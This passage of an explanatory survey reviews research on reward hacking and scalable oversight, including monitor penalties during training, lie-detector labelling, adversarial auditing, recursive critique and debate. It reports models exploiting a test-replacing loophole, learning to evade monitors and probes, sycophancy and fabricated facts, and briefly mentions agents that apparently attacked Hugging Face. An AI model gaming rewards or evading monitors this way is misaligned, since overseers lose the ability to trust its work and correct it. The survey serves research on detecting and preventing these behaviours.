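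A model may earn the reward early because the question is easy. If it can multiply 7 by 8 without writing out the steps, every forced answer will be correct and the area will be close to 1. The same happens if it has memorized the answer from its training data, which may or may not count as cheating. It might also solve the problem in the first few lines and spend the rest of its reasoning checking the result.

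A fair threshold also has to come from questions with the same format as the ones being tested. On a question with two options, such as those in Wen and colleagues' reading task, guessing earns an average reward of 0.5 at every cut, so an honest model would have an area of at least about 0.5 even if it understood nothing until the last line.

A model that has improved without exploiting a loophole may also need less reasoning than it did at the start of training. Wang and colleagues use the starting model's average as their threshold because that model can solve only the easiest problems, so its average reflects the effort those problems need. They treat a later model as suspicious if it needs even less effort on harder problems. This worked for small models in short experiments, but after longer training, a high score could mean either that the model had found a loophole or that it had become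 good at the task.

One way to check whether a model is using a suspected hint is to change the hint and ask again. If the model still succeeds early, it probably wasn't using the hint. This test requires someone to suspect a particular part of the prompt, so it is more useful for confirming an exploit than for discovering one.

The test can also miss exploits. An agent that spends hours searching for hidden answers succeeds only near the end, so its curve may look like that of an agent that did the work. The method works only if the model writes some reasoning that can be cut short. One of the small programming models learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison.

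More capable models will probably make the test less informative because they can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. This raises the curve for honest answers and brings it closer to the curve for exploits.

In April 2026, researchers proposed gradient fingerprints, a detector that uses the model's internal calculations instead of its forced answers. A gradient describes how to change each of the network's weights to make a given text more likely. The detector computes the gradient for a model's reasoning, compresses it and uses the result to judge whether the reasoning involves reward hacking. Unlike the truncation test, it doesn't depend on the exploit earning reward early in the reasoning. But it requires access to the weights, which outside auditors seldom have for commercial models. Internal detectors in general also warrant caution, since the probe failed on Wen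 and colleagues' RLHF policy.

### Frontier models in 2026

Decisions about what counts as cheating now affect basic measurements of what models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Even the lower figure, which treats cheating as failure, may be too high, because runs with undetected cheating would still count as successes.

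Monitors may also get less information from a model's reasoning than before. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it is harder to tell from the model's reasoning what the model is doing. Developers could make this worse by including a monitor's verdict in the reward, since a model might then learn to hide its exploits.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had been attacked that month. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

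## Training against a detector

A detector has no effect on what the policy learns if developers only use it to check finished work. They can also use it during training, for example by lowering the reward for outputs it flags. The reward then depends partly on the detector, and the policy can exploit the detector's errors like any other flaw in the reward.

### Why a penalty can favour the exploit that the detector misses

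Suppose an exploit earns 1 point if the detector misses it and loses 1 point if the detector catches it. The detector catches the usual form of the exploit 80% of the time, so that form is worth −0.6 on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1). It catches a rarer variant only 10% of the time, so the variant is worth 0.8. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, earning 1 point when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, so it is worth 0.4. The penalty removes the usual exploit but favours the variant, which earns twice as much as honest work on average.

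During this change, the flag rate can fall even as cheating increases. Suppose half of the policy's outputs are exploits when the penalty begins, and 5% of those exploits use the variant. The detector then flags about 38% of all outputs. If the policy later uses the variant every time, cheating doubles, but the detector flags only 10% of outputs, a drop of almost three quarters.

More generally, an exploit that the detector catches with probability *c* is worth 1 − 2*c*, and honest work that succeeds with probability *s* is worth *s*. The exploit pays better whenever

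*c* < (1 − *s*) / 2.

If honest work succeeds 40% of the time, the detector must catch more than 30% of attempts at each hack variant the policy might try. That threshold rises to 45% if honest work succeeds only 10% of the time, so harder tasks need better detectors. False alarms raise it further because they reduce the average reward for honest work.

### A loophole in a programming task

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested detectors during training in two studies. *Steering RL Training* (2025) ran each experiment with three random seeds. The follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), used ten seeds and trained for twice as long.

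Both studies trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model's program defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests. Nobody told the model about this loophole, and before training it used or tried to use it in only 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80–100 training steps in every run of the first study.

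A program that passed the tests earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and the usual penalty for a flagged program was 3 points. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns 0.8 points on average (0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3). Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time at the point when hacking typically began to rise sharply. If the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of them, they earn about 1.25 points on average (0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3), so honest work should earn more than exploits.

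An honest attempt may still earn less than an exploit on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a problem the policy can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0.5, while an exploit earns 0.8. One run in *Steering RL Training*, which used a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, failed this way. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the exploit's value to −0.1, but it would also have increased the penalty for each false alarm.

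These averages do not fully predict a run's outcome. By the same calculation, with a 70% accurate monitor, an exploit is worth 1.4 and honest work is worth 0.65. Yet none of the three runs with this penalty ended with a hacking rate above 20%, and three short runs are too few to determine why.

### Penalising flagged outputs or discarding them

Developers can discard flagged outputs instead of penalising them, so the policy learns nothing from them. The researchers call this screening. It avoids penalising honest work that the monitor flags by mistake, but it doesn't discourage the exploits that the monitor catches, and any exploit the monitor misses still earns its full reward.

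In the first study, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening. Even with a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was 0.9% with screening and almost zero with penalties. With a probe trained on examples of the loophole, one of the three screening runs learned to hack and none of the penalty runs did. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a monitor, caught roughly 85–95% of exploits but was right only about half the time during training. Two of the three screening runs that used it learned to hack, but penalties based on the same verdicts still gave some protection.

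Screening did less damage to programming ability than penalties did. At the same monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. More accurate monitors were associated with better programming under both methods, but the study found no significant relationship between monitor accuracy and hacking. With a perfect monitor, both methods produced policies that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

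The follow-up found a larger problem with screening, which failed to prevent hacking in four of ten runs even with a perfect monitor. The researchers had defined an exploit as a program that replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. A program that replaced the tests but also solved the problem passed the monitor and earned full reward, which reinforced replacing the tests. When the policy replaced the tests and its solution was wrong, screening discarded the output without penalizing it, so training did not discourage the behavior.

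Screening can also fail if it discards too much. In one run of the first study, the monitor flagged more than half of the outputs, so the few exploits it missed strongly influenced each update.

### How policies evaded the monitors

The follow-up used monitors that were not built around the known loophole, including a probe trained on other examples of deception and Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model given a general description of reward hacking. Wong and colleagues first applied each monitor as a simple penalty, and in most runs the policy still learned to hack. Policies trained against Qwen3 235B were only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse.

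The researchers compared these monitors with simulated ones that made errors at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's misses follow patterns that a policy can learn, and accuracy measured before training doesn't measure this difference.

The exploits changed in ways that would make them look more innocent to a reader. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of exploits without a monitor and 29% with one. The monitor had been instructed not to trust explanations. Test results printed with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the monitor's mistakes, so no single feature explains the evasion.

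This evasion also worked against other monitors. In three runs where the original monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other language models fell by 30–34% on the same outputs, although the policy had never trained against them. Using one of these models as an independent check would therefore also have given less accurate results.

Policies first evaded the probe by favouring exploits it already tended to miss. Later, their internal activity changed so that the probe scored text lower than it did when the researchers ran the same text through the original model. This happened even though the policies received only an ordinary penalty and no direct information about how the probe worked. Screening prevented the internal change, but some policies still found exploits the probe missed.

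Weak penalties did little to prevent hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed it more effectively but also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended in useless answers that avoided the penalty, such as a program that only printed "Hello, world!". Penalizing suspicious written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

A more capable language-model monitor was harder to evade, even though more and less capable monitors had performed similarly before training. With easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Wong and colleagues then combined changes like these in two other tasks. In one, a medical chat task, the policy could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved monitors reduced sycophancy there to the level seen in training without the loophole.

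In the other task, the policy wrote short biographies and earned too much reward for adding facts, whether or not they were true. The best language-model monitor stopped the policy from making up facts, but the best probe reduced the rate of made-up facts by only about 9 percentage points. That probe had caught 68% of exploits in its own test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

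Knowing the exploit in advance made a large difference in the programming task. A probe trained on outputs from three unmonitored runs prevented hacking completely when the researchers repeated those runs. It also suppressed hacking in runs with new seeds, but the policies' internal activity again shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. To build such a probe, researchers have to let the policy hack first and then recognise what it did, which is difficult if people can't see the flaw.

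### Lie detectors used when labelling answers

A developer can keep the detector further from the policy by using it only to prepare preference data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies such a method, called SOLiD. The detector is a probe that uses the original model's internal activity to classify responses as deceptive or not. Flagged responses go to an expensive labeller who can recognise lies, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who can't. The developer then trains the policy on the resulting preferences with ordinary RLHF.

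In each example, the model's instructions included sensitive information, such as a leak of the user's personal data, and the deceptive response hid or misrepresented it. The labellers were simulated. The cheap labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while a flagged lie was preferred to the truth only about 12% of the time.

The Llama models tested ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the detector was set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained policy's responses for the smallest model and 14% for the largest. This trend is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at exploiting the detector's mistakes. There were few experiments at the largest size, but the trend was still significant without them when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

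The detector missed 1% of the lies in labelled data, whereas the remaining 14% is the share of all the policy's responses that were undetected lies, measured at a different threshold, so comparing them doesn't show that the detector's error rate grew. Retraining the probe on the finished policy's activity left the results about the same, so the policy does not seem to have evaded the probe by changing its internal activity. The method also limited how far the policy could drift from its starting point, which may have helped.

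A cheaper version rejected every flagged response without consulting the expert labeller. It produced similar results, with about 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. This removes expert labelling from the later stages, but someone still has to provide labelled lies to train the detector.

Those examples also have to resemble the responses the detector will judge. When set to catch 90% of lies, a well-matched detector flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses for models above 1 billion parameters. A detector trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful responses from Qwen models at the same setting. In another test, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the truthful responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

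The task also suited a lie detector unusually well, because the truth was always in the model's instructions. Wen and colleagues' probe, which failed, may not have had this advantage. Hollinsworth and colleagues considered only deception that someone could detect from the conversation, so their results provide little evidence about lies that depend on hidden information.

### Training one model to find exploits and another to recognise them

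Developers could also search for exploits before the main training run. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second, the Auditor, learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker also earns reward for evading the Auditor, so each has to adapt to the other.

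The researchers need a way to choose training examples without labelling every exploit by hand. For each prompt, they have one response that people preferred and another that they rejected. The difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two gives a direction that stands for improvement. The score for a Hacker response is

*S* = (1 − *C*) × *G*,

where *G* measures how far its reward exceeds that of the preferred response, and *C* measures how closely its change from the rejected response follows the direction of improvement. A high *S* means that the response earned extra reward by changing something other than what people seemed to value.

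The main training run then multiplies the reward for each response by *A*^γ, where *A* is the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine and γ controls how severe the penalty is. In a test of 1,000 high-scoring responses, *A* averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response with the average genuine score would keep about 79% of its reward, and one with the average exploit score would keep about 4%.

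The results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, include a comparison that used the Hacker's exploits to retrain the reward model.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Average response length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
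| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did better than retraining on every measure, but the policy still gamed the programming tests almost five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 classified which programs gamed the tests, so these figures also depend on its ability to recognise gaming.

The Auditor was less reliable outside the domain where it trained. When trained on either sycophancy or excessive length, it detected the other fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75–0.77. Between programming exploits and either of these, the AUROC was 0.55–0.62, only a little better than guessing. The Hacker's exploits carried over to other domains more easily than the Auditor's ability to detect them. Training the Hacker only on programming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

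Beigi and colleagues stop updating the Auditor before the main training run. They argue that it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, so ordinary training should be less demanding for it. That seems reasonable if the Hacker is about as capable as the policy, but a more capable policy might find exploits that the Hacker never used.

The method also relies on human preferences to define improvement. If people prefer convincing wrong answers, as many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, those answers match what people rewarded, and the Auditor may classify them as genuine. The researchers acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies. Their method is better suited to flaws the reward model introduces than to flaws it learns from people.

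### Predicting which loophole a policy will find first

Even a serious flaw does no harm in training if the policy never produces an output that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict which known loophole a policy will exploit first. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems, and its only reward came from a language model judge that compared its answers with reference answers. Some judges of this kind accept meaningless responses as correct, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:".

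The researchers studied 14 patterns of this kind. For each one, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step gives the pattern's exposure, the number of times per step that it should initially earn reward. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so training should favor the first pattern even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

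The 36 main runs covered seven judges and both hard and easy problems. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice, and the researchers measured the share of these 200 responses that matched a pattern and that the judge accepted but a hidden checker marked wrong. They recorded an exploitation event when this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests.

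Events occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two components predicted different winners, and exposure was correct every time.

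These predictions cover only the first exploit. In three of the six further runs, another pattern had replaced it by the end, usually because the judge accepted the new pattern more often. Lyu and colleagues also simulated patching a loophole by automatically rejecting one pattern, and correctly predicted the next exploit in three of four runs. Fixing the exploit that people notice may therefore only lead to another one.

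In 33 of the 36 main runs, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns, because the original policy almost never did. When they trained a policy without this fine-tuning against a judge known to be vulnerable, it produced the patterns in only 5 of 76,800 samples, and no exploitation event followed. The three main runs without fine-tuning had no events either. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also had difficulty getting models to learn hacks unprompted, and its study of how hacking begins used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

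This is reassuring about these patterns at this scale, but Qwen3-4B learned to replace run_tests() without any such preparation. At its starting rate of 0.09%, it would have produced about one exploit or attempted exploit every four steps, an exposure of at most 0.23. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 led to an event in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. The experiments used different models, tasks and training settings, so a threshold from one can't show that another is safe.

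Hard problems increased the risk in both settings. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on problems that the policy rarely solved, where an accepted exploit was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. People are also likely to need the most help checking answers to those problems.

Measuring exposure could help developers decide which known flaws to fix first. But it requires a trusted way to recognise wrong answers that the judge accepts. Like the labelled benchmarks, it also covers only flaws that somebody has already thought of.

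## Asking people to judge critiques instead of answers

A detector's verdict is of limited use to someone who can't see the flaw, because they can't tell whether the verdict is right. A critique names a specific fault, so a person can look for it. For example, confirming that a program crashes on an empty list takes less skill than noticing the problem unprompted. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, a general method based on this difference, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

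### Assistants that help people judge harder tasks

The method repeats the same training procedure on harder and harder tasks:

1. People choose a task they can judge without help and use RLHF to train the first assistant on it.
2. People move on to a harder task. The first assistant helps them judge attempts at it, for example by summarising data or solving a smaller problem they have split off. Their ratings train a second, more capable assistant.
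3. The second assistant helps people judge attempts at a still harder task, and so on.

The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Known algorithms can take exponential time to find such a trip, but anyone can quickly check one. They acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception and suggest also asking for an explanation, which should be easier to judge. However, the hurried readers in the earlier QuALITY experiment got an argument with each answer, and those arguments misled them more often after training.

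Suppose a city wants a model to write 200-page reports on flood defences, which its officials don't have time to check in full. The city could first train three assistants. One finds the passage in a cited source that supports a claim, or reports that there isn't one. Another repeats the calculations, and a third looks for steps in the argument that don't follow. Officials can check samples of this work in minutes, so they can train the assistants with ordinary RLHF. They then use the assistants' findings to rate whole reports, and train the report writer on those ratings. The report writer could later help them judge a plan for the entire coastline.

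But suppose the writer omits every study that found a barrier would worsen flooding elsewhere. The report's citations, calculations and argument may all pass their checks, in which case training would reward the omission. Leike and colleagues say the checks must cover every aspect of the task, because the agent being trained might optimise a neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one agent propose the checks and another criticise them for omissions, but this works only if the second agent identifies the missing check.

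Some of the smaller judgements may also remain difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this even when they consider it on its own. Splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether alignment research can be divided this way.

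### How errors add up

Suppose a verdict on a report depends on ten smaller judgements, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each judgement to be right about 99.5% of the time. This calculation overstates the risk if the verdict can still be right despite some mistakes, such as a wrong judgement about a minor citation.

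Redundancy can help. If three checkers make each judgement and the majority decides, the result depends on how often they make the same mistake.

| Who makes each judgement | Each judgement right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 95% | 60% |
| Majority of three, with independent errors | 99.3% | 93% |
| Majority of three, who all fail together on 3% of judgements | 96.9% | 73% |
| Majority of three, who always make the same errors | 95% | 60% |

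In every row, each checker alone is right 95% of the time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the same condition for combining people with AI, which is that their errors must differ and there must be a way to exploit the difference. Three copies of one model may share most of their errors. Training against the checkers should also make shared errors more common, because the policy gets the most reward from outputs that fool a majority.

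People can also correct errors that cause a visible conflict. If a checker approves a total that contradicts a table elsewhere in the report, someone can investigate, but an omitted study may cause no such conflict.

Recursion adds another risk, because each assistant learns from judgements that earlier assistants influenced. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether small mistakes at one level cause larger ones at the next. They suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to look for such mistakes.

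### The first tests of AI critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find faults in summaries. Labellers read a summary of one aspect of a long passage and wrote down every fault they could find. Some also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit.

Labellers who were shown critiques found about 50% more faults. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Training on the unaided ratings would therefore have rewarded these summaries more highly.

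The labellers might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of critiques valid in both cases, 71% and 73%. The help therefore did make labellers better at finding flaws, but even with it they missed more than half, on a task that took at most about ten minutes.

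Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise flaws that it didn't state. They sampled two summaries and had the model choose the one less likely to contain a flaw. Separately, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged how serious the criticisms were. The summary with the less serious criticisms counted as the better one. If the model's direct choices are better than those based on its critiques, it has information about quality that the critiques don't convey.

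The direct choices were better for summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The gap varied across four artificial tasks. For example, direct choices were better on a logic problem, but critiques were better on addition. A gap doesn't prove that the model has identified a specific flaw, since it might recognise a careless author's style without identifying the error. Either way, the critique doesn't show the person what is wrong. Like the reporter in the vault example, the model may use information that it leaves out of its answers to people.

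Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work improved faster than the difficulty increased. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether this would remain true if models learned both skills through reinforcement learning. Their models had only imitated human examples, so they were unlikely to produce critiques that no labeller would have written. The researchers also warned that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a sound critique of a bad one.

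### CriticGPT and the bugs it invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and could tell which ones had found the bug because they had inserted it themselves.

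Other contractors reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ChatGPT without the special training both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for code with naturally occurring errors. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' lower performance mainly to their shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

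OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that CriticGPT produced far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented problems because people often deleted its comments. People with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would indicate equal performance.

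Invented bugs matter because a person who can't check them may reject good work. Longer critiques include more real bugs but also more invented ones. The researchers developed a search method to control this trade-off, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. The contractors also had no gold labels, so persuasive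 but false critiques could have raised the 24% figure.

A better test would be to train one coding model on ratings made with the critic's help and another on ratings made without it. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would improve training. They acknowledged that a critic's consistent biases could make training worse. They also described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and did not know whether further steps would work.

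More capable models still make mistakes of this kind. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked frontier models to compare two machine learning research proposals at a time, one with a planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their choices. The models also favoured specific, conventional procedures even when those procedures contained the flaw.

### Critiques of critiques among people

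If a critique is easier to judge than an answer, a critique of that critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied hurried evaluators.

In their protocol, two people answer a question and explain their reasoning. At the critique level, someone reads both answers and gives their own answer with reasons. At the next level, another person reads the two answers and two critiques, then answers the question. Accuracy at every level is therefore how often the final answer is correct, which doesn't directly measure how well anyone judged a critique.

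The researchers recruited 32 participants with bachelor's degrees and used 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tests. CET-6 is a university English exam, GAOKAO is China's university entrance exam, and KAOGONG is its civil service exam. The visual puzzles also came from KAOGONG.

A second-level critique depends on four earlier pieces of work, so it takes about five times as much total effort as a single answer. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared such critiques with majority votes that took the same effort.

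| Test | One answer | Majority vote of five answers | Majority vote of critiques, same effort | Second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| GAOKAO Math | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| GAOKAO Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| KAOGONG reasoning | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Second-level critiques were much more accurate than single answers, but most of that gain also came from voting. On four of the five tests, the second-level critique beat the better vote by no more than one question, or about 1.6 percentage points. On GAOKAO Math the margin was 4 points, which is still small for 64 questions.

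A third level, tested on two exams, beat the best vote that took equal effort by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in maths. Recursion may help slightly, but chance could explain much of the difference.

### People judging a model's critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues next used Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 72 billion parameters to write the answers and critiques. They chose harder exam questions, including English questions from the TEM4 test, on which the models outperformed the participants. People could see the earlier outputs but judged only the last set.

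| Test and model | People alone | AI answers | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging AI second-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAOKAO Math, 7B | 43.75% | 46.09% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
| GAOKAO Math, 72B | 43.75% | 63.28% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
| TEM4 English, 7B | 34.38% | 52.34% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
| TEM4 English, 72B | 34.38% | 65.62% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

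In the first row, people did better after seeing the model's work than either they or the model did alone. The reported improvements are 7.03 points when people judged answers and 8.59 when they judged critiques, but the first is measured against the accuracy of the AI's answers (46.09%) and the second against that of its critiques (47.66%). Switching from answers to critiques raised people's accuracy by only 3.1 points, or two questions if this test also had 64. Their average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale.

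In three of the four rows, people did worse with second-level critiques than with first-level ones. On English, people judging the larger model's critiques were 1.6 points less accurate than the critiques themselves. The model also had its largest lead over unaided people on that test, and people judging its answers were only 1.6 points more accurate than the answers themselves.

In this part of the study, the researchers did not compare the results with votes of equal effort, so some of the improvement may come simply from combining several attempts. They also removed questions that a model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. This made sense for studying variation in the model's outputs, but it excluded the cases where every answer shared the same error. Those cases are especially important for oversight, because people can't use disagreement between answers to notice the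 error.

### Models judging their own critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues tested recursive critique with various models doing all the work, on maths, science and other questions. In most settings, critiques at any level gave little or no improvement over the original answers.

In a closer analysis of two models, repeated critique rarely corrected an error that both inputs contained, which may explain this result. When Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters was given one correct and one incorrect answer, its critique reached the correct answer 55.5% of the time, but this fell to 1.1% when both answers were incorrect. When both critiques were wrong, its second-level critique corrected them only 1.6% of the time. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, did better with two wrong answers, at 13.6%, but it also sometimes rejected two correct ones.

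On maths questions that Qwen had answered correctly less than 70% of the time, its score did rise slightly at each level, from 31.7% for answers to 35.9% for third-level critiques. Some of this may be a selection effect. Questions chosen for their low scores include some on which Qwen was unlucky, so a fresh attempt would probably score somewhat higher anyway.

In a small feasibility study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using an AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The participants may have agreed more closely because they had better information or because the same critique influenced them all, and four ratings can't show which. The AI rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it, though it had flagged several in human critiques. One participant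 who consulted the original paper worried that the AI critique might be biased.

In the recursive critique experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues only prompted existing models, none of which had been trained to fool the critic. People were therefore correcting ordinary mistakes rather than exploits that training had reinforced. A critic rewarded for winning approval might also learn to defend such exploits.

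The difference in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of repeated oversight in four games. Success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger. For a given difference in strength, the success rate was highest in debate, in which two systems argue before a judge.

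## Debate between two AI systems before a human judge

A person who reads only a critique may be unable to tell a sound objection from a misleading one. Debate lets the other side respond. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, who picks the winner. Each system then has an incentive to point out flaws in its opponent's argument that the judge might miss.

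### How a debate works

In the simplest version, a debate has four steps:

1. Both systems see a question and each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
2. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both systems better at winning.

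After training, developers can use a system's first answer without holding a debate. They can also train a reward model to imitate the judge's verdicts, as in RLHF.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have known either fact. Each debater only has to answer the opponent's last point, so they don't list every advantage of both places. If Alice dropped Alaska and suggested Hawaii, she would lose, since Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer. A debate can therefore be short even when a complete argument would be very long.

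### A false count narrowed to one number

The paper's clearest example concerns prime numbers. Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to some large number. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to count them all. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts must be wrong, so her opponent, Bob, challenges that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

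Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then tests whether 15 is prime. 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six and split the ranges truthfully, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. Even a range of about a million numbers needs only 20 splits.

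### The central assumption and the complexity result

Debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, both systems' best strategy should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. Leike and colleagues asked whether the assumption holds for statements that are not easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters much better than themselves at persuasion and deception.

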